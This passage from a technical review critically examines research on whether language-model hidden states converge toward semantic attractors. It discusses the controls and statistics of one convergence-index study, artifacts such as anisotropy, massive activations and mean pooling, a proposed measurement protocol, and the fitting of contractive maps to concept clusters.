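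In all three models, the index is near zero in the early layers and starts to rise sharply around the midpoint. The nine peaks fall between 75 and 86 percent of the way through the network, much later than the peak for translations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is at about 40 percent. The two results are compatible because the inputs differ and the index can rise without related inputs moving closer together.

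The late peaks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Pandey and colleagues divide the layers into an encoding phase (the first quarter), an elaboration phase (the middle half) and an output preparation phase (the last quarter), and place convergence in the elaboration phase. In TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, however, every peak falls in the last quarter. They report that the cosine between consecutive layers drops there to between 0.60 and 0.70, a turn of 46 to 53 degrees at each layer. So the hidden states are still changing direction quickly at the depth where the categories are furthest apart. They do not appear to be settling, though they could still be attracted toward a moving path.

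### What each control can test

In the first control, the researchers assign the 30 words to categories at random and recompute the index. Its peak falls to 0.02 or 0.03. At any single layer the expected value is exactly zero, because random labels make every pair of words equally likely to count as related. The peak is slightly above zero because it is the highest value across all layers.

The control shows that the real categories match some structure in the hidden states, but not how that structure arose. Relabelling the words doesn't change their hidden states, so the index would collapse whether the layers had pulled the animals together or pushed the vehicles away. Random labels also can't separate meaning from other properties that differ between the categories. If emotion words were more common than names of vehicles, for example, or took fewer tokens, the index could reflect that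 difference, and random labels would remove that effect too.

The second control shuffles the layers. Pandey and colleagues report that this eliminates the "monotonic rise" of the index, and infer that the order of the layers is responsible for the convergence. But the index after each layer depends only on the hidden states after that layer, so shuffling reorders the values without changing them or the peak value. Twelve different values have about 479 million possible orders, and only one rises throughout, so shuffling would eliminate a rise whatever its cause. Running the model with its layers in a different order would be more informative. The original curve is not monotonic either, since it peaks two to five layers before the end.

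The most important baseline is an untrained network, because it shows what the architecture does on its own. Pandey and colleagues use a control with random embeddings to attribute effects to trained weights, and they report in their abstract that all four of their main effects vanish under it. They give figures for two of the effects, but not for the convergence index. The differences in bending between prompt families shrink to less than 0.05 radians, and the cosine between consecutive layers stays above 0.92. Small steps between layers are evidently not a sign of attractors, since they appear here without any learned structure.

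Even a value near zero would reveal little about the layers, because random embeddings don't connect "cat" with "dolphin" and no later computation could be expected to group them. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them would be a more useful test. If the index still rose, the architecture would be amplifying a grouping already present in the embeddings, whereas a flat index would mean that the trained layers were responsible for the convergence.

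A fourth control repeats the two-dimensional plots with different projection methods. The choice of method does not affect the index, which the researchers compute in the full space.

### Whether the p-values can be trusted

The paper gives p < 0.001 for the convergence result, based on a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks two sets of numbers together and checks whether one set tends to rank lower. The two sets are presumably the within-group and between-group distances. For one category, these would be the 45 distances among its ten words and the 200 distances between those words and the other twenty.

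The test assumes that the distances are independent, but they are not. If the hidden state for "ferry" is unusual, its 9 distances to other vehicles and its 20 distances to animals and emotions all change together, yet the test counts them as 29 separate pieces of evidence. All 435 distances among the 30 words come from just 30 vectors, so there is far less evidence than the test assumes, and the p-values are probably too low. The researchers correct for the number of tests, but not for dependence within each one. The confidence intervals have the same weakness if they come from resampling distances rather than words.

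This problem is well known in other fields that work with pairwise distances. *Cross-study Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method* (2019), a study of how people sort website content into groups, points out that the distance between cards 1 and 2 is not independent of the distance between cards 1 and 3. The usual solution is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of whole items, recomputes the score, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled score is as high as the real one. Every shuffle uses the same distances, with the same dependence among them, so the comparison is fair. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) had only eight participants, who form 28 pairs, and used 10,000 such shuffles.

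Permutation tests also exist for scores very similar to the convergence index. *State-transition dynamics of resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2023) divides the average dissimilarity between brain scans of different people by the average between scans of the same person, and tests the ratio by shuffling the scans. Ecologists use analysis of similarities, which subtracts the average rank of the within-group distances from the average rank of the between-group distances and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Apart from the ranks and the scaling, this is the same subtraction as in CI.

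The random-label control is already nearly a permutation test. There are more than 900 billion ways to divide 30 words into three groups of ten, which is more than enough for such a test. Pandey and colleagues report a spread of only 0.01 around the random-label values, while the lowest real peak is 0.38. If these figures are accurate, a full permutation test would almost certainly confirm that the three categories separate. The flaw in the Mann-Whitney test therefore affects the stated certainty more than the finding itself. Neither test can show that a different choice of animals and vehicles would give similar values.

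### Ambiguous words

Pandey and colleagues also study a case where hidden states move apart. They use 15 pairs of sentences, each pair using one word in two senses, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits. In GPT-2, the average distance between the two hidden states grows from 0.11 at layer 0 to 0.67 at the last layer. They report this as a 5.6-fold increase, compared with 4.9-fold for TinyLlama and 5.1-fold for Qwen2.5. For comparison pairs with unambiguous words, the factor is 1.1.

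The growing distance between the two vectors for "bank" is evidence that the model uses context to interpret the word, which it would have to do with or without attractors. Explaining the separation by two basins would require the two runs to start in almost the same state and separate because of that small initial difference. Only the vectors for "bank" start almost the same. The other words in the two sentences differ from the beginning, so the complete states of the two runs were never close, and attention carries information from those words into the vector for "bank" at every layer. To look for two basins, one would have to construct states between the two senses and see which sense the later layers move them toward.

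The result for unambiguous words is harder to understand. Attention passes context to those words too, so their hidden states should move apart somewhat when the sentences differ. The comparison sentences had matching grammar, and their content may have been too similar to change the hidden states much.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

A more basic problem is that the numbers for ambiguous words may not be real measurements. In the caption of the figure that plots them, Pandey and colleagues describe a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data", which normally means values invented for testing software. The phrase could be left over from a draft, with real measurements now in the figure. But the distances in the caption, 0.103 and 0.666, are almost the same as those in the text, 0.11 and 0.67, so both may come from the same mock data.

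The increase also has three different values: 5.6 in the text, 6.5 in the caption, and about 6.1 from dividing 0.67 by 0.11. Rounding can't explain the 5.6, because the lowest ratio compatible with the rounded distances is about 5.8. Averaging the ratios of the individual pairs might explain it. According to the text, the distance in GPT-2 starts growing at about layer 5, or 42 percent of the depth, but the summary table puts the start at about 22 percent.

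The mention of mock data applies only to this figure. The convergence index values are consistent with one another, since the overall peak for each model equals the average of its three categories. However, all nine confidence intervals, covering three models and three sets of words, extend exactly 0.04 to either side of the peak. This is odd because intervals obtained by resampling usually differ in width and are often lopsided. Rounding to two decimals may hide some variation, but it would be good to check the intervals against the raw output. The paper points to a public repository for its code, prompts and raw results. A week after publication, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, had no linked datasets or comments.

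Pandey and colleagues are also inconsistent about prompt length. They describe their prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long, but their examples for the three categories are single words. This affects how to interpret the index because the first token of a prompt often behaves unlike the rest. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, related or not, because the state at an early position dominated the average. He observed this in Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, and excluded the first token afterward.

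If a prompt is just "cat", and "cat" is a single token with nothing before it, its only hidden state is at the first position. If all such states were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.9995 or more, the distances between them would be at most about 0.03, but an index of 0.53 requires an average between-group distance of at least 0.53. So if Qwen2.5-1.5B behaves like its smaller predecessor, bare single-token words could not have produced the reported values. Longer prompts, or a special token before each word, would avoid this problem, but the results could then depend on what was added.

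### The nearest independent test

No replication appears to have been published. The study by Cárdenas Piepereit comes closest, although its main purpose was to transfer hidden states from one model to another. He took 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of synonyms, none of them similar in spelling, and compared the similarity within each pair with a distribution of similarities for other pairs. He repeated the test at five depths in each of four models.

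Associated words were significantly more similar than the baseline at all five depths in Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. In Phi-3-mini the result was borderline at most depths, and in FLAN-T5-base, the only model in the set with an encoder, it was significant only at the first and last layers tested. Synonyms were significantly more similar than the baseline at every depth only in Mistral-7B, and at one layer of Phi-3-mini they were less similar than the baseline, at 0.689 against 0.805. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that in most of these models the clustering reflects which words occur together in the training text more than it reflects shared meaning.

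He also ran the baseline that the convergence index lacks, using versions of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base with random weights. None of 20 tests was significant, which supports the view that the grouping of related words depends on training. However, the study is a small single-author preprint, and a test on 12 pairs can miss weak effects, so these results don't prove that an untrained network groups nothing. Because he compares related pairs with a baseline at each depth separately, his results don't show whether those pairs get closer from one layer to the next. They do suggest that some grouping is present well before the midpoint, where the convergence index starts to rise.

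### Which of the four claims the study reaches

The convergence index measures separation, the first of the four claims. If the reported values are correct, animals, vehicles and emotions become much easier to tell apart in the later layers of three small models, and the random-label control makes chance an unlikely explanation. Cárdenas Piepereit's result with untrained networks makes it more plausible that training causes the separation.

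The study doesn't establish the second claim, that the members of a category move closer together, because it never reports D_within separately. The nearest thing to evidence is a set of plots in which a category's words start out scattered and end up in a compact cluster. These plots show two dimensions out of 768 or more, and points can move closer in those two while moving apart in the others. Pandey and colleagues note that none of their quantitative results depends on the plots. Publishing the D_within curve would be an easy fix, since computing the index already requires computing D_within.

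The experiments don't test the third or fourth claim. The researchers never displace a hidden state to see whether it returns, and the model applies each layer only once, so they can't observe whether a state persists under a repeated map. Their description of the layers as guiding representations toward "semantic attractors" is an interpretation of the separation.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call all their findings observational and say that three decoders of at most 1.5 billion parameters cannot support claims about transformers in general. They also describe their prompts as linguistically narrow and note that averaging over tokens can hide what happens to individual ones. They propose activation patching as the next step, which means replacing a hidden state during a run and observing the effect. Patching would show whether the geometry influences the model's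 output, but it would not by itself show whether the altered state returns to its path.

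## Measurement effects that can mimic or hide convergence

The convergence index is the difference between two average distances. Both averages depend on choices unrelated to meaning, such as whether to scale the vectors to unit length, which tokens to average and how long the prompts are. Some of these choices make hidden states appear to converge when they do not, while others hide a real separation, so the errors do not all favour the attractor interpretation.

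### A shift shared by all inputs

Adding the same vector to every hidden state can raise the cosine between them without bringing them closer together, as in the earlier example with (10, 10). A smaller shift of (2, 2) moves (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 2) and (2, 3). The two vectors are still 1.41 apart, but their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.92, and the distance between them after scaling each to unit length falls from 1.41 to 0.39.

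The same shift lowers the convergence index. Let (0.8, 0.6) be a state related to (1, 0), and (0, 1) an unrelated one. Before the shift, their unit-length distances from (1, 0) are 0.63 and 1.41, a difference of 0.78. After the shift, they are 0.16 and 0.39, a difference of 0.23. The related inputs seem to have converged and, judging by the index, the groups seem to have partly merged, even though the raw distances have not changed.

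Unit length is arguably the right scale, because attention and feed-forward blocks work on a normalized copy of the residual stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSNorm, the version used in Qwen3-4B. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Without the weights, this step keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. In the example, the normalized states are 2 apart before the shift and 0.55 apart after it. The next block therefore receives a much smaller difference, so the change in angle may well affect what the model does.

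How much the shift matters depends on the network. The learned weights can shrink the coordinates that carry it, and a block's weight matrices can be insensitive to its direction. GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). Subtracting the average and rescaling turns both (1, 0) and (3, 2) into (1, −1). The shift disappears because it is equal in every coordinate. LayerNorm would leave most of a shift that affected only a few coordinates. In either case, the residual stream still carries the full difference of 1.41, and a later layer could restore the original angle by subtracting (2, 2).

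### The same index from different causes

Pandey and colleagues published the index but not the two averages used to calculate it. To see what this leaves open, suppose that all related pairs have the same cosine similarity and all unrelated pairs share a different one. The distance for each pair is then √(2(1 − cos)).

| Case | Within-group cosine | Between-group cosine | Within-group distance | Between-group distance | CI |
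|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Groups turn away from each other | 0.30 | −0.25 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Members draw together | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Everything points the same way | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Everything spreads out | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

An index of about 0.4 can arise without any contraction, when the between-group cosine falls from 0.30 to −0.25 and related inputs stay where they were. It can also arise when the distance among related inputs nearly halves. (The version without contraction needs two groups. Three groups of ten with a within-group cosine of 0.30 cannot all point that far from one another. Their average between-group cosine has a floor of about −0.19, which limits the index to 0.36.)

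When related inputs have a cosine of 0.99 and unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.98, the index is only 0.06, yet the unrelated inputs are 1.4 times as far apart as the related ones. Cosines of 0.50 and 0 give the same ratio. If the hidden states went from the first pair of values to the second over a few layers, the index would rise sevenfold. A reader might take this for convergence, even though the distance between related inputs would have grown from 0.14 to 1.00. Dividing the two distances instead of subtracting them avoids this error, but the ratio becomes unstable when the distance between related inputs is close to zero.

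### What GPT-2's anisotropy allows

Anisotropy therefore limits how high the index can go, which gives a rough way to check published values. The peak for animals in GPT-2 was 0.43, at layer 9. Since the within-group distance cannot be negative, the between-group distance must average at least 0.43, and its square must average at least 0.43², or 0.185. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the average cosine between animals and other words can be at most 1 − 0.185/2, or about 0.91. The real limit is lower because animals don't all have the same hidden state. If they are 0.5 apart on average, the limit drops to 0.57.

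Ethayarajh's average cosine of about 0.6 for random words in GPT-2's middle layers is well below the limit of 0.91. *All Bark and No Bite* reports the average cosine for every layer, based on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. At layer 9 it is 0.466, which is also far below the limit and corresponds to a distance of about 1.03. If animals and other words are that far apart, an index of 0.43 requires an average distance of 0.60 among the animals, or a cosine of about 0.82, which is plausible.

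At the last layer, the average cosine is 0.885 and the typical distance is at most 0.48, so an index of 0.43 would require all animals to have almost the same hidden state. The index may therefore fall after its peak because anisotropy grows, even if the categories remain just as distinct in relative terms.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is harder to check. Its peak of 0.55 for animals means the average between-group cosine is at most 0.85. That is well below the 0.99 for random hidden states in Qwen3-8B, but the comparison is inconclusive because the baseline comes from a different model.

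### A few dominant coordinates

*All Bark and No Bite* reports that three of GPT-2's 768 coordinates account for 71 percent of the average cosine at layer 9 and 97 percent at the last layer. A large, constant coordinate adds roughly the same amount to every cosine, which hides differences without changing which pairs are most alike. A large coordinate that varies is worse because it can determine which pairs look similar.

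To find out how often this happens, the study removed the three coordinates that contributed most to the cosine and compared the new similarities with the old ones. The new similarities explained 49 percent of the variation in the old ones at layer 9 and 23 percent at the last layer. Raw distance is no more reliable. After the three most variable coordinates were removed, the remaining distances explained 0.2 percent of the variation in the original distances at layer 9.

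These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In GPT-2's last layer, setting them to zero hardly changed the model's predictions. A distance can therefore depend mainly on coordinates that have little effect on the output.

The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers of the four models tested. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot.

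Ethayarajh found that uses of the same word in different sentences become less alike in the upper layers, until in GPT-2's last layer they are hardly more similar than random words. But after the correction removed five coordinates, uses of the same word stayed much more alike than random words in every layer. A late decline in similarity among related inputs can therefore come from a handful of coordinates. This may not apply to the late declines in similarity between translations in Llama and Bloom, which involve newer models and whole questions, but it would be easy to test with the same correction.

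### Massive activations at the first token

Massive activations are an extreme case of the same problem. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found a coordinate with a value of about 2,600 where the median was 0.2. Over 100 different texts its average was 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left accuracy on standard tests at 69 percent, but setting them to zero reduced it to 37 percent. The model needs these values, yet they carry almost no information about the text. (The zeroing experiment in GPT-2 had little effect, probably because it came in the last layer. Sun and colleagues intervened where the massive activations first appear.)

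In many models the massive activations are at the first token, so mean pooling adds a very large, nearly constant vector to every average. For example, a set of five-token prompts might all have the same hidden state at the first token, at right angles to all the other states. The average of the other four tokens' states might have length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between the averages for related prompts and 0 for unrelated ones. After the pooled vectors are scaled to unit length, the distances between them depend on the length of the first token's state.

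| Length of first token's state | Within-group distance | Between-group distance | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| First token left out | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

The index rises from near zero to 0.40 even though the tokens that carry the meaning never change. Related prompts also move further apart on this measure, from 0.004 to 0.97.

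Real models show a similar change with depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token outweighs the others by more than 1,000 to 1 in the middle layers and by less than 10 to 1 near the end. The other tokens' states start to grow at 40 to 60 percent of the depth. Pandey and colleagues' index begins to rise at about the midpoint and peaks at 75 to 86 percent. If their averages included such a first token, its declining share could produce part of that curve. Recomputing the index without the first token would show whether it does.

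The middle layers also look compressed for the same reason. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues arrange a prompt's hidden states as the rows of a matrix and ask how much of the total squared length lies along a single direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. They prove that the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

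σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

With c = M/R, at least (c + α)/(c + 1) of the total therefore lies along one direction. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and a hundred others have length 1, c is 10,000 and the share exceeds 99.9 percent whatever directions the other vectors point in, even if α is 0.

An experiment on LLaMA3 8B supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token, which kept that token's hidden state at an ordinary length. Their entropy score, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. They believe the compression is useful, since simple classifiers did best when trained on hidden states from 25 to 75 percent of the way through the model. A low entropy score for the tokens of one prompt does not mean that different prompts have come closer together.

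The first token's state resembles an attractor more than any category of words does. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B this state becomes very large at layer 7 and has nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks throughout the later layers. But this happens regardless of what the input means, and no attraction is needed to keep the direction stable, because a small update barely turns a large state. If a state has length 1,000 and a layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles, the direction turns by only 0.6 degrees.

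This matters for the convergence study because its prompts present animals, vehicles and emotions as single words. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that any two tokens in GPT-2's first position have an average cosine above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. At that similarity, the average distance is at most 0.14, so the index cannot exceed 0.14. If the study had run "cat" and "sedan" through GPT-2 as single tokens with nothing before them, it should not have found index peaks of 0.38 to 0.43. The same problem came up for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and putting text before the words would again avoid it.

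The three models may not have received the same kind of input. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that Llama and Mistral models put a special start token before every text, while Qwen and Pythia do not. "Cat" would therefore normally be the second token in TinyLlama, which follows the Llama design, but the first in Qwen2.5.

Leaving out the first token does not always remove the massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without a start token, Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop instead. LLaMA2-7B has them at both the first token and the first full stop or line break. In some models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of", which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes as having weak semantics. Two paraphrases can therefore have very different pooled vectors just because only one ends in a full stop.

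### Prompt length

Even without massive activations, mean pooling makes long prompts look alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token's hidden state as a vector shared by all tokens plus an independent random part. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared vector and shrinks the random part by a factor of √n. For prompts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

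1 / (√(1 + c/m) · √(1 + c/n)),

where c is the squared length of the random part divided by that of the shared vector. (This c is unrelated to the norm ratio above.) The cosine rises with both m and n, whatever the prompts are about.

GPT-2's average of 0.466 at layer 9 corresponds to c = 1.15. Two unrelated prompts of 5 tokens would then have a cosine of 0.81, and two of 15 tokens a cosine of 0.93. Suppose all animal prompts have 15 tokens and all others have 5. The distance among animal prompts is then 0.38, and the distance from animal prompts to the others is 0.51. The index is therefore 0.13 for animal prompts and −0.10 for the others, even if the texts are random.

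In this model, unrelated prompts of 15 tokens are only 0.38 apart, too close to produce an index of 0.43. At 5 tokens they are 0.61 apart, which is far enough. Words in a real prompt share a topic, so its tokens are not independent and their differences cancel less completely than the formula assumes. The calculation is still a good reason to report the exact length of every prompt.

Mean pooling also discards how a prompt's token states are spread around their average. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) sets out to quantify this loss. For example, a prompt with token states (2, 1) and (0, 1) and a prompt with token states (1, 2) and (1, 0) both average to (1, 1), so the pooled distance between them is zero even though they have no token state in common.

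### Shared words

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words. Before the first layer, their pooled vectors are identical because averaging ignores order. This is true even in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token, because both sentences use the same positions. The distance between them therefore starts at zero and can only grow. Paraphrases chosen to share few words start far apart, so the distance between them can shrink much more. If the paraphrases converge across layers while the reordered sentences diverge, the difference could partly reflect how the researcher chose the pairs.

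A comparison therefore needs sentence pairs that separate wording from meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) pairs each sentence with a paraphrase, a version with its words scrambled, and a shuffled list of its content words. Other pairs keep many of the words but change who does what to whom, or what a word such as "not" or "all" applies to. If a measure of convergence depends on meaning, it should place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning.

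Wu and Khosla used their sentences to test whether 16 language models arrange the same inputs in the same way, by correlating the models' tables of pairwise distances. Changes to logical scope lowered the agreement more than the other changes of meaning they tried. For ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. An average over all pairs can therefore hide differences among close neighbours.

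The convergence index has the same limitation. Most of its pairs are distant, such as an animal and a vehicle, so a high value can show that the broad categories are distinct without showing that sentences with the same meaning cluster.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Reporting the highest value across layers also adds bias. If each of a model's 28 layers independently has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 percent. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5 percent.

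This bias probably explains very little of the separation that Pandey and colleagues found, because their random-label values are also peaks across layers, yet are less than a tenth as high. The location of the peak is less certain, since small changes in the prompts could move it by several layers. Wu and Khosla describe a related case from work on whether larger models have more similar representations. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for model width and the choice of layer, the trend largely disappeared for global similarity but remained for close neighbours.

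### A measurement protocol

A study that wanted to show convergence could avoid most of these problems as follows.

1. Choose the tokens, the distance measure and the range of layers before computing any results. If the best layer has to come from the data, select it on half of the prompts and report the values for the other half. The held-out half should contain new words or sentences, not new phrasings of the same ones.

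2. Plot the within-group and between-group distances as separate curves, using both raw vectors and vectors scaled to unit length after centring. Centring means subtracting an average vector, and it has no effect on raw distances. The average should come from a large set of other texts, at the same layer and with similar prompt lengths. Centring just two vectors on their own average always gives a cosine of −1. Use the same average for every group, because subtracting each group's own average would remove the separation between groups. A third pair of curves with standardized coordinates would show whether a few of them dominate.

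3. State whether the model adds a start token. Report the results with and without all tokens that have massive activations, and compare the mean-pooled vector with the last token's hidden state.

4. Match related and unrelated prompts for length, punctuation, word frequency and the number of words they share. Include pairs with similar wording and different meanings.

5. Run the same prompts through several networks with random weights, and through networks that keep the trained embeddings but have random layers.

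6. Resample whole prompts to get confidence intervals, and shuffle the labels of whole prompts to get p-values. If several prompts are versions of one sentence, keep them together. When a sample of ten words is drawn with replacement, a tenth of the pairs will on average match a word with itself, at distance zero. A true within-group distance of 0.60 would then appear as 0.54 and raise the index by 0.06, so leave those pairs out.

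7. Claim convergence only if the within-group distance falls from an earlier layer to a later one, and falls by more than the distance between matched unrelated prompts. If it falls only after scaling to unit length, describe the result as a change in angle.

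## Fitting contractive maps to groups of related prompts

The convergence index describes hidden states one layer at a time and doesn't identify the process that produced them. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose that a contractive map acts repeatedly on the hidden states of related prompts, and they fit such a map to each group. Their abstract goes further and describes layers as contractive mappings toward "concept-specific Attractors". If that is right, related inputs actually move closer together, and small disturbances die out. The evidence is how well the maps fit, so it matters whether they would also fit a model that works differently.

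### Iterated function systems and the collage theorem

An iterated function system is a finite collection of contractions on the same space. It starts with any closed and bounded set of points, applies every contraction to the whole set, combines the results into a new set, and repeats. *Structural characterization of chaos game fractals using small-angle scattering analysis* gives the standard result that these sets approach a single limit, whatever the starting set. This limit is called the attractor of the system.

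For example, take a filled triangle and three maps, each of which moves every point halfway toward a different corner. Applying all three maps once turns the triangle into three half-size copies. Applying them again gives nine quarter-size copies, and the limit of repeating this is a fractal called the Sierpiński triangle. With only one of the maps, the triangle shrinks toward that map's corner. A system with a single map is an ordinary contraction, and its attractor is a single point.

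The collage theorem works in the opposite direction, from a target to the maps that could produce it. Vacher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound*, gives a version for a single contraction T that multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1. If T moves a point y by at most ε, then y is within

ε / (1 − c)

of the fixed point of T. To see why, call the fixed point p and the distance from y to p D. Going from y to p by way of T(y) costs at most ε for the first leg. Since T leaves p where it is, the second leg is at most cD. So D is at most ε + cD, which rearranges to the bound.

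The rule x → 0.5x + 1 from the first section moves 2.2 to 2.1. Here ε is 0.1 and c is 0.5, so the fixed point can be at most 0.2 from 2.2, and it is exactly that far away, at 2. The bound is looser when the contraction is weaker. With c = 0.99, the same small movement guarantees only that the fixed point is within 10 of the starting point.

The bound also holds for sets. If the maps turn a shape into a collage of smaller copies that nearly covers the original, their attractor is close to that shape. In *Solution of an inverse problem for fractals and other sets*, Barnsley, Ervin and colleagues (1986) applied contractions to the problem of finding a short, approximate description of any bounded set. The theorem later became the key result behind fractal image compression.

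This generality makes it hard to infer a mechanism from a good fit. An engineer can find contractions whose attractor resembles a photograph of a face, even though the camera didn't produce the photograph by applying contractions repeatedly. Similarly, contractions that reproduce a cluster of hidden states may not be what the layers compute.

### Fitting a map to a concept

For each concept, such as Python code, Chytas and Singh fit a separate affine map T(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector. They also fit n, the number of times to apply the map. Applying T n times to a prompt's hidden state at layer 0 should give approximately its hidden state at a chosen later layer.

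To choose the later layer, they average the hidden states of each concept's prompts and use this mean as their estimate of the attractor. They then compute

separation = inter − intra

at every layer, where inter is the average distance between the means of different concepts and intra is the average distance from a prompt to its own concept's mean. The layer with the highest separation wins. (They name cosine similarity as their distance measure. A similarity would reverse the meaning of the score, so they presumably use one minus the cosine.)

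In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the chosen layer depends on the concept. It is layer 19 for programming languages and layer 24 for a set of fictional authors, while other groups of prompts have their best layers at 18 and 27. These layers are roughly 56 to 84 percent of the way through the model, which overlaps with the late peaks Pandey and colleagues found.

The overlap is unsurprising because separation is nearly the same measure as the convergence index. Separation differs mainly in using distances to and between means instead of distances between individual prompts. Like the index, it can rise without contraction within a concept.

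### A constant map fits any tight cluster

Suppose A is zero and b is the mean of the Python prompts at layer 19. The map then sends every input to that mean. This is the strongest possible contraction, because any two states end up at distance zero. Applying it again changes nothing. Its average error is the average distance from the prompts to their mean, which is the intra term above.

A contractive map with a small error therefore exists for any tight cluster, however the cluster arose. The constant map would fit equally well if the prompts had been just as close together at layer 0, or if a single layer had detected Python code and added a large stored vector while the other layers contributed nothing. Choosing the layer by separation score makes this problem worse, because the score favours layers where the intra term is small and the constant map fits well.

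A better test would compare the fitted map with the constant map on prompts not used in the fitting. Suppose the late states of new Python prompts have an average squared distance of 4.0 from the mean late state of the original prompts, and the fitted map reduces the squared error to 3.9. The early state would then explain only 2.5 percent of the variation in the late state. If the error fell to 1.0, the late state would depend strongly on the early state, which the constant map cannot capture. Even then, this relation could come from one linear step rather than many small ones.

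The fitted number of repeats doesn't show whether the map describes the actual process either. Let m be the cluster's mean and let T(x) = m + a(x − m), which keeps a fraction a of each deviation from the mean. After n repeats, the fraction left is aⁿ. Ten repeats with a = 0.5 and five with a = 0.25 both leave the same fraction, about 0.001, so they give exactly the same final states and can't be distinguished by the start and end points alone. The hidden states in between could distinguish them, because repeatedly applying a map that describes the actual process should produce states close to those.

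### More parameters than measurements

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so an unrestricted matrix A has about 16.8 million entries, and b adds 4,096. Chytas and Singh used 100 code samples to estimate the means for programming languages. That many prompts would provide only 409,600 target values, or one for every 41 parameters. With 20 prompts, there would be about 200 parameters per target value.

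Requiring the map to be contractive rules out many solutions but still leaves much of the map undetermined. The starting states of 100 prompts differ from one another in at most 99 independent directions. The data do not constrain the map in the other 3,997 directions, so the fitting method determines its behavior there. Most small disturbances to a hidden state would lie largely in those directions. The fit could therefore be perfect on all 100 prompts and still provide almost no evidence about whether a disturbed state returns.

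Because the residual stream can grow with depth, two Python prompts may be further apart in raw distance at layer 19 than at layer 0. No contractive map can fit that increase exactly, and the best fit may place both prompts close to the mean. This would look like strong attraction even though the model had pushed their states apart.

### A separate map for each concept

A contraction takes every starting point to the same place, so the map fitted to Python prompts would also take Java code or a recipe to the Python point. The map works as a description of Python prompts only because the researchers apply it to no other prompts.

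The model gets no such label and has to detect from the tokens that a prompt contains Python, using the same weights for all prompts. Assigning inputs to the right destination is the difficult part, and the researchers do it in advance when they fit a separate map for each concept. An attractor account of the model would need either one rule with several basins, like x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ in the first section, or a way for the hidden state itself to select the map.

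The problem is clearest in the last token's hidden state. Before any attention, this state is just the last token's embedding, so all questions that end with a question mark start from the same vector. A single map must send them all to the same place. Fitting a separate map for each topic lets questions on different topics go to different places, because the topic label supplies information that the vector lacks. In the actual model, attention supplies that information from the earlier tokens.

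Combining the separate maps into one iterated function system doesn't give each concept its own attractor, because the whole system has only one. That attractor also contains points that no concept's own map would reach, such as those produced by applying the Python map and then the Java map.

Vacher offers a more natural link between transformers and these systems. In this construction, each token picks one other token at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, and takes its update from that token alone instead of averaging over them all. Each set of picks defines one map, and the average over all possible picks equals the output of the real attention block. The probabilities depend on the current hidden states, so the same model parameters can process different prompts differently. Vacher also tracks the full array of token vectors rather than a summary.

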